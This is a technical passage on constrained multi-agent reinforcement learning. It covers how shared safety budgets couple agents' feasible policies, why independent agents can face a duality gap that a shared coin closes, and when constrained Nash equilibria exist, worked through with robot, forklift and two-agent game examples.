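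Under a shared budget, one agent's behavior can also limit which policies are feasible for another. Suppose the shares of time that two repair robots spend damaged may add up to at most 0.2. If the second robot's share rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the first robot's limit falls to 0.05, although its own transitions and costs have not changed. If the second robot's share rises above 0.2, the first has no feasible policy, not even "always slow". Alatur and colleagues therefore define each agent's feasible policies in terms of the other agents' policies. The collision cost in their example does not split into one part per agent, so the other agents' policies also affect its coefficients.

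The table compares the three changes for the first robot. The cost and limit columns refer to its own cost, and the last two columns give its best response.

| Change | Cost under old policy | Limit | New chance of moving fast | New reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2/9 | 1.30 |
| Fast moves always cause damage | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1/9 | 1.10 |
| Each damaged step costs twice as much | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2/19 | 1.15 |
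| Other robot uses more of the shared budget | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2/19 | 1.15 |

### No fixed set of frequencies for each agent

A single agent in a CMDP chooses an occupancy measure from a fixed convex set. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021), in *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, explain that this approach does not carry over directly to games because the strategies of all the players together determine the occupancy measures, so it is unclear what set each player is choosing from.

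While the forklift keeps clear, the robot can reach the points on the line from "always slow", at $(1,0,0)$, to "always fast", at $(0,\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. If the forklift always crosses, the line runs from $(1,0,0)$ to $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The two lines meet only at "always slow". The robot's policy in turn determines how often the forklift acts while the robot is damaged.

It is harder to prove that an equilibrium exists when the frequencies a player can reach depend on the other players' policies. The usual proofs need a convex and compact set for each player that stays the same when the others change their policies. For games with finitely many states, Altman and Shwartz used the set of all probability distributions over a player's state-action pairs. Most of these distributions are frequencies that no policy can produce, so the definition of a best response has to include the flow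 equations. With infinitely many states, the set of all distributions is no longer compact.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak instead treat all the players as one decision-maker who can choose their actions jointly. The joint occupancy measures then form a convex and compact set, which is not guaranteed when the players act independently. Summing these measures over the other players' actions gives each player its own convex and compact set, which contains all of that player's best responses.

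For the robot, this set is the triangle whose corners are "always slow", "always fast" with the forklift clear, and "always fast" with the forklift crossing. The forklift's policy still determines which points in the triangle the robot can reach. The proof uses the triangle only as a fixed set.

### How far a small change can move the cost

The forklift changed its behaviour completely. Now suppose agent $i$ keeps its policy while the others change theirs slightly. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Let $\delta$ be the largest such distance, over all states, between the others' old and new joint policies.

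Imagine two runs, one with the old policies and one with the new, that share their random draws as far as possible. At each step where the runs still agree, the others' actions differ with probability at most $\delta$. The chance that the runs have parted by step $t$, counting from 0, is therefore at most $(t+1)\delta$. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected costs at step $t$ differ by no more than this. Writing $C_i$ and $C_i'$ for agent $i$'s normalised discounted cost before and after the change,

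$$|C_i'-C_i|\le(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(t+1)\,\delta=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

*DICE* (2026), a paper on coordination among language-model agents, uses the same kind of paired runs to show that the state frequencies shift by at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total variation. The remaining $\delta$ in the bound comes from the other agents acting differently in the same state.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $100\delta$. A policy that is 0.05 under its budget is certain to stay within it only if $\delta$ is at most 0.0005, which means the others can act differently on about one step in 2,000. Changes by several agents add up, so if ten others each change their policies by 0.0001, the joint change can be almost 0.001, nearly twice that limit.

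*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a similar bound for total discounted value, with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator. In a numerical example where the total is at most 10, a 5% change at every step can reduce it by 5. Oberman explains that one factor of $1-\gamma$ arises because the changes accumulate over time, and the other because each change puts all later value at risk. Normalising the loss to a single step removes one of these factors.

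Some systems come close to this worst case. Suppose another agent used to leave a fire door alone but now jams it with probability $\delta$ at each step, and a jammed door costs 1 per step forever. The normalised cost rises from 0 to $\delta/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.0005$, this is about 0.048, close to the worst case of 0.05. A 100-step test would probably miss the change, because in about 95% of such tests the door would never jam.

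The bound is much better if the other agent has little influence on transitions. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, separates the direct effect of a changed action on cost from its effect through later states. Applying this to one other agent with influence $I$ gives

$$|C_i'-C_i|\le\delta\left(1+\frac{\gamma I}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

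If $I=0$, the margin of 0.05 covers changes up to 0.05, a hundred times as large as before. With $I=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it covers changes up to about 0.025.

### Systems that forget the difference

The general bound assumes that two runs never rejoin after they diverge. The robot's runs often do, because it loses only one step when it breaks down.

This matters most for long-run averages. Zhang and Ross (2021) show in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that the standard discounted bounds on the effect of a policy change become meaningless as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) notes that the true difference in average reward stays finite in this limit.

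A bound based on how fast the system forgets its starting state avoids the problem. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the transition matrices before and after the others change their policies, and let $d$ and $d'$ be the long-run state frequencies, written as row vectors. Since $d=dP$ and $d'=d'P'$,

$$d-d'=d(P-P')+(d-d')P'.$$

Suppose each step under $P'$ reduces the distance between any two state distributions to at most a fraction $\rho<1$ of what it was. Then

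$$\mathrm{TV}(d,d')\le\frac{\max_s\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid s),P'(\cdot\mid s)\big)}{1-\rho}.$$

Radanovic and colleagues prove this result with $\rho=e^{-1/\omega}$, where the mixing time $\omega$ measures how long the starting state keeps affecting the probabilities of later states.

When the robot moves fast with probability 2/9, the crossing forklift raises the robot's chance of damage on each normal step from 1/9 to 2/9. The largest change in the transition probabilities is therefore 1/9, and $\rho$ is 2/9. The bound allows the damage frequency to rise by 1/7, or about 0.14, and it actually rises by 0.08. The general bound with $\gamma=0.99$ allows a change of 100, which is useless for a cost that cannot exceed 1.

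If the robot's budget were 0.15, its old policy would have a margin of 0.05. The mixing bound would then guarantee that the robot stays within budget as long as the forklift crosses on at most 35% of steps, although the true limit is about 59%.

Instead of the mixing time, Zhang and Ross use Kemeny's constant, which is the average number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run frequencies. The constant is small when the agent can get anywhere quickly. Their bound uses its largest value under any policy, and in a game that maximum has to account for the policies other agents may learn.

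Suppose the forklift keeps clear of the robot's route but parks in front of the repair bay with probability $w$ at each step, and the robot stays damaged until it finds the bay free. Under its old policy, the robot is damaged for a share

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9+1-w}$$

of the time. This is 10% when $w=0$, 18% when $w=0.5$ and 53% when $w=0.9$. A small increase in $w$ also has about a hundred times as much effect near $w=1$ as near $w=0$. A designer who measured how quickly the robot recovered before the forklift learned to park there would greatly underestimate how much the next small change could matter.

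## Why agents who act independently lose the duality guarantee

If the forklift and the repair robot belong to the same firm, one designer can choose both policies together, so neither machine is an unpredictable part of the other's environment. This brings back the single-agent problem only if the machines can coordinate their random choices. In the single-agent problem, replacing the safety limit with a suitably weighted penalty leaves no duality gap.

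### The team as one agent

When every agent in a cooperative team sees the state, the designer can treat the team as one agent whose action is the list $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The agents share a reward $r(s,a)$ and a safety cost $c(s,a)$, and the unknowns are the values of the joint occupancy measure $x(s,a)$. The resulting problem is Altman's program with joint actions, so all the single-agent results apply, including the zero duality gap.

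The program grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson reduce this burden by splitting the joint problem into pairwise regions and combining them with Lagrangian duality.

Even a team that can solve the program may be unable to carry out the solution. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives a probability for each combination of actions. Agents that draw their actions separately can follow such a policy only if it factors into one policy per agent:

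$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^n\pi_i(a_i\mid s).$$

Alatur and colleagues give this requirement as the intuition for why single-agent duality does not carry over to teams.

Without a budget, requiring agents to act independently does not worsen the best achievable result. The joint problem then has a deterministic optimal policy, which assigns one action to each agent in each state, so every agent can follow its own part. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) has a related result for two opposing teams. If the game has a saddle point, where neither team gains by changing its strategy alone, random signals that carry no information about the state of the world help neither team.

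A budget can make randomisation necessary, but with only one budget, some optimal joint policy randomises in at most one state, between just two joint actions. If these differ in only one agent's action, that agent can randomise alone. The difficulty arises when they differ in the actions of two or more agents, who then have to switch together.

### Averages that independent policies cannot produce

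When a traffic light makes two cars take turns, their state-action frequencies are the average of those from two pairs of independent policies. In one pair, the first car always crosses at once and the second always waits. In the other pair, the cars swap roles. Cars that choose independently cannot produce this average, because they would sometimes cross together.

The frequencies that independent policies can reach therefore do not form a convex set. For two agents, a joint occupancy measure comes from independent policies exactly when

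$$x(s,a_1,a_2)\,X(s)=x_1(s,a_1)\,x_2(s,a_2)$$

for every state and pair of actions, where $X(s)$ is the total frequency of the state and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the per-agent measures. For the traffic light, the left side is $\tfrac12$ when the first car crosses and the second waits, but the right side is $\tfrac14$.

These equations multiply unknowns together, so a linear program cannot include them. *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhou and Huang, 2024) concludes that the team problem is in general highly nonconvex and very different in structure from the single-agent one. Many primal-dual algorithms for teams rely on strong duality (a zero duality gap), which no one had formally proved for the team problem. The paper proves that strong duality fails there by showing that independent policies impose a nonconvex quadratic constraint on the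 occupancy measure.

With several budgets, independence can even leave a team without a feasible policy. Suppose two cleaning robots each work in the east or west wing of a building every night, and residents of each wing accept noise on at most half of all nights. The robots disturb one wing if they work together and both if they split up, so the two noise frequencies add up to 1 plus the frequency of splitting up. The residents' limits allow a total of at most 1, so the robots can never split up. If they follow independent stationary policies, they can only avoid splitting up by both working in one fixed wing, which disturbs its residents every night. If they use a shared coin flip to pick a wing for both of them each night, they disturb each wing on half of the nights and meet both limits.

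This cannot happen with one budget, because some deterministic policy always has the lowest expected cost. If any correlated policy is feasible, that deterministic policy is too, and it needs no coordination. Alatur and colleagues suggest it as a safe starting point for learning.

Some teams that share a budget still have no duality gap. One example is the two repair robots with a joint damage budget of 0.2, provided that neither affects the other's transitions. Reward and cost are then each a sum of one term per robot, so the problem is linear in the two robots' occupancy measures, and each measure has its own fixed convex set. A multiplier of 3 is optimal for both robots, and their best combined reward is 2.6, twice what one robot earns with a budget of 0.1.

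### A game with a duality gap

Alatur and colleagues use a small cooperative game to prove that a duality gap can occur. Each of two agents chooses once between actions 1 and 2. They share a reward of 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they choose differently. The safety cost is 1 if both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the budget for the expected cost is $\tfrac12$.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second agents choose action 2. If they draw independently, the expected reward is

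$$3(1-p)(1-q)+2(1-p)q+2p(1-q)+4pq=3-p-q+3pq,$$

and the expected cost is $pq$. For a given cost $k=pq$, the reward is highest when $p+q$ is as small as possible, which means $p=q=\sqrt k$. The reward is then $3-2\sqrt k+3k$. Within the budget, this is highest at $k=\tfrac12$, where each agent chooses action 2 with probability of about 0.707 and the reward is

$$4.5-\sqrt2\approx3.086.$$

Alatur and colleagues give 3.09, which one later line of their paper rounds to 3.

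Now replace the budget with a multiplier $\lambda$. The Lagrangian is

$$3-p-q+3pq+\lambda\left(\tfrac12-pq\right).$$

With $q$ fixed, this is a straight line in $p$, and the same is true with the roles reversed, so some pair of deterministic choices is always best. If both agents choose 1, the value is $3+\lambda/2$. If both choose 2, it is $4-\lambda/2$. Choosing differently gives $2+\lambda/2$, which is never best. The dual function is therefore

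$$D(\lambda)=\max\left(3+\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 4-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right),$$

and its lowest value is 3.5, at $\lambda=1$. The duality gap is $3.5-3.086$, or about 0.414. The Slater condition does not prevent it, since the agents can keep the cost at 0 by always choosing action 1.

| Rule | Reward | Cost | Lagrangian at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both always choose 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Each chooses 2 with probability 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
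| Each chooses 2 with probability 0.707 | 3.086 | 0.5 | 3.086 |
| A shared fair coin decides for both | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both always choose 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |

At the best multiplier, the safe deterministic policy ties with an unsafe one whose cost is twice the budget. The single repair robot faced a similar tie, but there the policy the designer wanted was among the tied ones. In this game, the best feasible independent policy has a Lagrangian value of only 3.086 at $\lambda=1$, and no other multiplier makes it the best choice either, so a designer who tries every multiplier and solves each resulting problem exactly will never find it.

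With a budget $b$ and a shared coin that selects action 2 with probability $b$, the agents earn $3+b$. Without the coin, their best reward stays at 3 until the budget reaches $\tfrac49$, because an agent that occasionally picks action 2 independently usually does so while the other picks action 1, and that mismatch earns only 2. Above $\tfrac49$, their best reward is $3-2\sqrt b+3b$, which reaches 4 at $b=1$. As a function of the budget, the best reward without a coin lies below the straight line from 3 to 4, which leaves a gap between the best feasible reward and the lowest dual value. With a budget of 0.4, for example, independent agents earn at most 3, while agents with a coin earn 3.4.

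### What a shared coin is worth

The dual value of 3.5 is also what the agents earn with a fair coin, and the two numbers agree for a general reason. Once the multiplier is fixed, the team faces an ordinary MDP with joint actions. Some deterministic policy is optimal for it, and independent agents can follow that policy. Allowing correlated policies therefore does not change $D(\lambda)$ for any $\lambda$. For correlated policies there is no gap, so the lowest value of $D$ equals the best correlated reward. It follows that, for any finite cooperative team that sees the whole state,

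$$\text{duality gap}=\text{best correlated reward}-\text{best independent reward}.$$

In the two-agent game, 0.414 is the most that the team should pay for the use of a coin.

The coin helps only if both agents see the same toss. Suppose a designer trains the team with a multiplier that moves back and forth around 1, so that both agents choose action 1 in half of the rounds and action 2 in the other half. If the team picks one round at random and both agents use their policies from it, the expected reward is 3.5 and the cost meets the budget. If each agent picks its own round, the expected reward falls to 2.75. Separate picks keep the cost within the budget in this game but can be dangerous in others. For example, two cars trained to take turns would cross at the same time on a quarter of their trips.

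A clock can sometimes replace the coin. If the agents play the game many times and the budget applies to the average cost, they can choose 1 on odd rounds and 2 on even ones, which earns 3.5 per round without randomness. The cleaning robots can alternate wings too. Over a few rounds, a clock may not close the gap completely. With three rounds and a total budget of 1.5, the best independent plan is to choose 1 together in one round, choose 2 together in another, and randomise separately in the third. This plan earns 10.086 in total, compared with 10.5 for a team with a coin.

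Agents that rely on a clock also have to stay synchronized. If two cars take turns at a junction and one car's count is off by one trip, both cross on every second trip.

### A collision budget on a grid

Alatur and colleagues also tested a problem with many states. Two agents start in the bottom-left cell of a four-by-four grid and have six steps to reach a target cell with a reward of 10. Other cells also have rewards, and the team's reward is the sum of what both agents collect. If the agents share a cell other than the start or the target, they collide and incur a cost of 1. The expected cost must be at most 0.1.

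Alatur and colleagues propose a method in which the agents take turns. One solves its induced CMDP, subject to the shared budget, while the other keeps its policy fixed. The agents start from a joint policy with no collisions. Over 20 runs, their cost rose to about the limit, and in the final policies they collide once with probability 0.1.

In one solution of the dual problem, the agents collide once in every run, at ten times the permitted cost. An exact solution can therefore be unsafe, as in the two-agent game. This does not show how often a primal-dual learner would reach this solution, because a dual problem can have several solutions and some may be safe.

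### Duality theorems for teams

Some published theorems establish strong duality for cooperative teams, which appears to contradict these examples. The theorems concern decentralised constrained partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which cooperating agents cannot see the full state and may each see something different. Whether the theorems conflict with the two-agent game depends on whether the team may use a shared random draw.

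*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) states the theorem for agents that randomise independently, with no common randomness. The two-agent game is a counterexample to this version. If the agents play it once and then move to a state with no further rewards or costs, the problem satisfies the theorem's assumptions, including a finite set of actions and bounded costs, but has a duality gap of 0.414.

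The error comes from combining two ways of averaging policies. The proof uses a minimax theorem to swap the order of choosing the best policy and the worst multiplier. For a team that maximises reward, the theorem requires a convex set of policies and a Lagrangian whose value at an average of policies is at least the average of its values at those policies.

Averaging the agents' action probabilities keeps them independent, but the Lagrangian can fail this condition. In the game with $\lambda=1$, the Lagrangian is 3.5 when both agents always choose 1 and when both always choose 2. Halfway between, each agent chooses 2 with probability 0.5 and the Lagrangian is only 3.

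The other way is to draw one of the two policy pairs at random and have both agents follow it. The Lagrangian then equals the average of its values for the two pairs, as the minimax theorem requires, but the agents' actions are correlated. The proof has each agent draw its policy independently and treats the set of such distributions as convex. However, averaging two of these distributions generally gives a joint distribution in which the agents' policies are correlated, which is outside the set.

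Later in 2023, Khan and Subramanian, in *A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs*, changed the class of policies so that the team draws all the agents' policies jointly before the first step, and each agent then follows its own. With this joint draw, the set is convex and the duality gap is zero. If the Slater condition also holds, an optimal multiplier exists. This agrees with the two-agent game, where a joint draw earns 3.5.

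Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, acknowledge that independent randomisation generally produces a nonconvex set, so duality may fail. They also work out which kinds of randomisation give a team more options:

- If each agent draws its whole policy separately before the start, the team gains nothing over independent randomisation at each step.
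- If the team draws its policies jointly, it is enough to draw from deterministic ones.
- If there are finitely many possible observations, a coordinator can replace the draw at the start. The coordinator sees only what all the agents see. At each step, it randomly selects a rule for each agent that turns the agent's private information into an action.

A team with such a coordinator still needs shared randomness. Khan and Subramanian note that one agent could make the random draw and tell the others. The agents could also start with the same list of random numbers, so they would not need to communicate about the draw while they work.

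A single joint draw keeps only the expected cost within the budget, as with the robot that picked its policy before starting. If many teams play the two-agent game repeatedly and each keeps its first toss, half of them incur a cost of 1 in every round. If each team instead follows a list with a new toss for every round, its own average cost approaches $\tfrac12$.

### Multipliers without the guarantee

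Researchers often train teams with multipliers anyway. Alatur and colleagues cite earlier studies of cooperative teams that reported good experimental results with Lagrangian methods but proved no guarantees. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) cites results showing that the duality gap is zero for a single agent, warns that it can be positive for a cooperative team, and develops a primal-dual method for such teams.

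Silva (2026) is similarly cautious in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*. Silva trains five agents to defend a simulated company network, with limits on downtime, false alarms and firewall changes. Silva cites Altman's theory of constrained MDPs but notes that this multi-agent problem, with neural networks, is nonconvex. Silva therefore uses multipliers as a practical way to enforce the limits, without treating them as proof that the agents will stay within those limits.

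A positive gap does not mean multipliers always do worse in practice. Chen and colleagues developed a decentralised method that works on the policies directly, without a dual problem, and compared it with a primal-dual method. Neither outperformed the other in their numerical examples.

Another response is to prove a weaker guarantee. In *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study networks of agents that act independently given the state, each with its own safety constraint. They point out that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. Their method instead converges to a first-order stationary point, where the slopes of the Lagrangian indicate no adjustment to the policies or the multipliers. To limit communication, each agent exchanges information only with its neighbours, and the resulting error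 shrinks exponentially as the neighbourhood grows.

In the two-agent game, three independent policies are first-order stationary points, and all three are feasible. The best independent policy is one of them and earns a reward of 3.086. In another, both agents always choose action 1, and the team earns 3. In the third, each agent chooses action 2 with probability $\tfrac13$, and the team earns 2.667.

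## Equilibria in which every agent respects its safety bound

A team with a shared reward has a best feasible policy, even if no multiplier leads to it. Rival agents usually have no joint policy that is best for all of them, so theorists look for an equilibrium instead. With safety budgets, the equilibrium must also be feasible, and each agent may consider only changes to its own policy that keep it within its own budgets.

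### What a constrained Nash equilibrium promises

Let $R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$ and $C_{i,k}(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$ be agent $i$'s long-run reward and safety costs when it follows $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. A feasible set of policies is a constrained Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$,

$$R_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\le R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\quad\text{whenever}\quad C_{i,k}(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\le b_{i,k}\ \text{for every } k.$$

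In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy solves its induced CMDP, the single-agent problem it faces while the others' policies stay fixed. Agent 1 may make any policy change that keeps it within its own budgets, even if the change pushes agent 2 over its budgets.

The definition assumes that no agent will exceed its budget to earn more. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues acknowledge in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) that players may choose strategies that are infeasible together. They note that the usual answers are agreements, self-restraint or outside enforcement such as regulation.

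In the two-agent game with a duality gap, the agents choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Their common reward is $3-p-q+3pq$, and the cost $pq$ may be at most $\tfrac12$. With $q$ fixed, the reward changes by $3q-1$ per unit of $p$. The first agent's best response is $p=0$ if $q<\tfrac13$ and the largest $p$ that satisfies $pq\le\tfrac12$ if $q>\tfrac13$. If $q=\tfrac13$, every $p$ is equally good. The second agent's best response to $p$ follows the same rule.

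The game therefore has two isolated equilibria, at $p=q=0$ and $p=q=\tfrac13$, and a curve of others. Every pair with $pq=\tfrac12$ and both probabilities between $\tfrac12$ and 1 is an equilibrium, because each agent would gain reward by choosing action 2 more often but has already reached its safety bound. On this curve the reward is $4.5-p-q$, which runs from 3 at either end to 3.086 in the middle.

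| $p$ | $q$ | Reward | Cost | Cost if the second agent switches to $q=1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.667 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.833 | 3.067 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.707 | 0.707 | 3.086 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. At $p=q=\tfrac13$ the agents receive less reward than if both always chose action 1, but neither can do better by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium also does not keep an agent safe if another one deviates. At $p=1$, $q=\tfrac12$, the second agent can double the cost by itself, and doing so would raise the reward from 3 to 4.

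When there are several equilibria, agents can exceed the safety bound even if each computes an equilibrium correctly. Suppose the first agent finds $(1,\tfrac12)$ and the second finds $(\tfrac12,1)$, and each plays its own part. Each expects the cost to equal the budget exactly, but both always choose action 2, so the cost is twice the budget.

### Who gets the budget

On the curve, each agent has its own multiplier for the shared budget. The first agent is content with its $p$ when $3q-1=\lambda_1q$, which gives

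$$\lambda_1=3-\frac1q,\qquad \lambda_2=3-\frac1p.$$

For example, at $p=0.6$ and $q=0.833$, the multipliers are 1.8 and about 1.33, so a small increase in the budget would benefit the first agent more. At the ends of the curve, the agent that always chooses action 2 can have any multiplier from 0 to 1, while the other agent's multiplier is 2. The multipliers are equal only at $p=q=\sqrt{1/2}$, where both are about 1.586. An equilibrium where all agents have the same multiplier for a shared constraint is called a normalised equilibrium, a notion that dates back to a 1965 paper by J. B. Rosen. The two isolated equilibria are also normalised, since the budget does not bind there and both multipliers are 0.

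These three points are also the first-order stationary points of the team problem. A designer who optimises for the whole team uses one multiplier for all agents, which rules out the other points on the curve. Agents that each solve their own constrained problem have no reason to use the same multiplier, so they can settle anywhere on the curve.

Rosen also allowed the agents' multipliers to differ by fixed weights. If the first agent's multiplier must be twice the second's, the normalised equilibrium on the curve moves to $p=\tfrac12$, $q=1$, so the choice of weights determines how the agents share the budget.

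The division of a shared safety bound matters more when rewards are separate. In the example of the two repair robots, their damage frequencies may sum to at most 0.2, and each robot earns 1 plus 3 times its own damage frequency. If the first robot uses 0.05 and the second 0.15, neither can gain without exceeding the shared bound, and the same is true of every other split of the full 0.2. The first robot's reward can therefore be anything from 1 to 1.6, depending on how much the second leaves it. Requiring equal multipliers does not determine the split, because a multiplier of 3 works for both robots in every case.

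Suppose a fast move earns the second robot 5 instead of 3, so that its reward is 1 plus 7 times its damage frequency. The only normalised equilibrium gives the second robot the whole budget, for a combined reward of 3.4. An even split would earn 3.0, and giving everything to the first robot would earn 2.6. All three allocations are still constrained Nash equilibria. Equal multipliers favour the agent that earns most from each unit of risk. This is efficient if the rewards are in comparable units, but the first robot's owner may consider it unfair.

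### An existence proof for separate Markov chains

In 2008, Altman and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists when each agent controls its own finite Markov chain and the agents affect each other only through rewards and costs. In one of their examples, mobile phones transmit to the same base station, and each phone's signal interferes with all the others. Each phone observes the state of its own radio channel, can influence that state by turning its antenna, and has a limit on its average power.

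The proof makes three assumptions:

- Each agent's chain has a single recurrent class under every stationary policy.
- Each agent has some policy that keeps all its costs at least a fixed margin below their budgets, whatever the others do. This is the strong Slater condition.
- Agents do not observe their realised costs, from which they could infer the others' states and actions.

The first step is a linear program for one agent's best response. Because the chains are independent, the chance of finding the other agents in particular states and actions is the product of their separate frequencies. Agent $i$'s average reward for a state-action pair is therefore

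$$\bar r_i(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{s_{-i},a_{-i}}\Big(\prod_{l\ne i}x_l(s_l,a_l)\Big)\,r_i(s,a),$$

and the same formula with $c_{i,k}$ gives its average costs $\bar c_{i,k}$. With these coefficients, the best-response program is the linear program of the agent's induced CMDP, in its long-run-average form. The other agents' policies appear only in the coefficients, because the balance equations contain only the agent's own transition probabilities. The solutions form a convex and compact set, since any average of two optimal solutions is also optimal.

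Next, the proof combines these programs into one map. It takes a list of frequencies, one set per agent, turns them into policies, and returns every list in which each agent's frequencies are a best response to the others' policies. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, a list that is among its own best responses. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point if the lists come from a convex, compact set, the best responses to each list form a non-empty convex set, and the map has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of lists and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the lists.

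The proof that the best-response map has a closed graph uses the Slater condition. Suppose the other agents' policies converge, and agent $i$'s best responses converge to frequencies $x$. By continuity, $x$ meets the budgets at the limit. If $x$ were not optimal there, some feasible $y$ would earn more. The Slater condition provides a policy strictly within every budget. Mixing a small enough share of its frequencies into $y$ gives a blend that is also strictly within every budget and still earns more than $x$. When the others' policies are close enough to their limit, this blend remains feasible and earns more than agent $i$'s best responses to them, which is a contradiction.

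The first assumption serves a similar purpose. In Kallenberg's three-state example, an agent that never leaves state 3 spends all its time there, while one that leaves with any positive probability eventually spends all its time in state 2. An arbitrarily small change in one agent's policy can therefore cause a large jump in its state-action frequencies, and so in the other agents' costs.

Conversely, every stationary equilibrium corresponds to a fixed point of the map, so the linear programs describe all of them. But Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding a fixed point, and Altman and colleagues point out that finding equilibrium policies is hard even without constraints.

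### Games with no equilibrium

If the Slater condition fails, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose a robot can take a short route, which earns 1, or a long one, which earns 0. A forklift can wait on the short route or stay away. It earns 1 if it waits and meets the robot, loses 1 if it waits and the robot takes the long route, and earns 0 if it stays away. Each meeting counts as 1 toward a safety bound $b$ that applies only to the robot.

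If the robot takes the short route with probability $a$ and the forklift waits with probability $w$, the robot's cost is $aw$ and the forklift's expected reward is $w(2a-1)$. With $b=0.1$, the only equilibrium is $a=0.5$, $w=0.2$. The robot would prefer to take the short route more often, but its cost already equals the bound $b$. The forklift is indifferent between waiting and not waiting.

When $b=0$, no pair of policies is stable. If the forklift never waits, the robot always takes the short route, so the forklift prefers to wait. If the forklift waits with any positive probability, the robot must always take the long route, so the forklift prefers to stay away. The robot always has a feasible policy, since the long route has zero cost, but that cost equals the bound and leaves no margin. The robot's best reward drops from 1 to 0 as soon as $w$ rises above 0. Even a single agent in a slightly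 uncertain environment would face this jump.

An equilibrium exists if the forklift must also respect the limit on meetings. In this equilibrium, the robot always takes the short route and the forklift stays away, because waiting there would break the forklift's own limit. Whether an equilibrium exists can thus depend on which agents the designer holds responsible for a cost.

*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an even simpler game without an equilibrium. Each of two agents chooses a number between 0 and 1 and wants its own number to be low, but its constraint requires the other's number to be at least $\tfrac12$. If both numbers are at least $\tfrac12$, either agent can lower its own to 0 without breaking its own constraint. The numbers could represent how often each of two cars gives way. If each car's collision budget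 depends only on how often the other gives way, neither car has a reason to give way.

### Games with a common state

Cars at the same junction, or robots in the same warehouse, share a state, so each agent also affects the others' transitions. Altman and colleagues note that equilibrium strategies in such games may have to depend on the whole history when long-run averages are used. Discounted games are easier to handle because the discounted frequencies always change continuously with the agents' policies.

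Jaśkiewicz and Nowak review the existence results for the discounted case. Altman and Shwartz (2000) proved that a stationary equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions. They too applied Kakutani's theorem to frequencies, and they used the sensitivity analysis of linear programs to establish the continuity they needed. Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma (2006) allowed a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, and covered some games with infinitely many states by approximating them with finite games.

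That approximation requires the process to be very unlikely to jump far out of a large finite set of states in one step. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak consider this restrictive and point out that a later paper wrongly took it to hold for all transition probabilities. A process that always moves two states up is a counterexample. Their own proof uses no finite approximations and allows some unbounded costs. They first assume bounded costs and a positive chance of starting in every state, so that each set of frequencies determines exactly one policy. They then reach the general case as a limit of such games.

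The theorem's Slater condition requires that, for any stationary policies of the other agents, each agent has some policy that keeps every cost strictly below its budget. If the repair robot starts in its normal state, it meets this condition even when a forklift may cross its route, because it is never damaged if it always moves slowly. If the robot starts damaged and the forklift may block the repair bay forever, the condition fails, and the theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

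### Shared budgets without a convex feasible set

A shared budget often violates these conditions, because one agent can use so much that the others have no feasible policy, as with the two repair robots. Jordan and Kamgarpour describe two classical theorems for one-shot games with continuous strategies. Debreu's 1952 theorem lets each agent have its own constraints but requires every agent to have a feasible response to anything the others do. Rosen's theorem drops that requirement, but all agents must face the same constraints, and the feasible combinations of strategies must form a convex set.

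Rosen's theorem applies to the two robots if they choose their damage frequencies, because their budget limits a sum. It does not apply to the two-agent game, where the bound limits a product. The pairs $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$ are both feasible there, but the cost at their midpoint is 0.5625, which exceeds the bound, so the feasible set lacks the convexity that the theorem requires.

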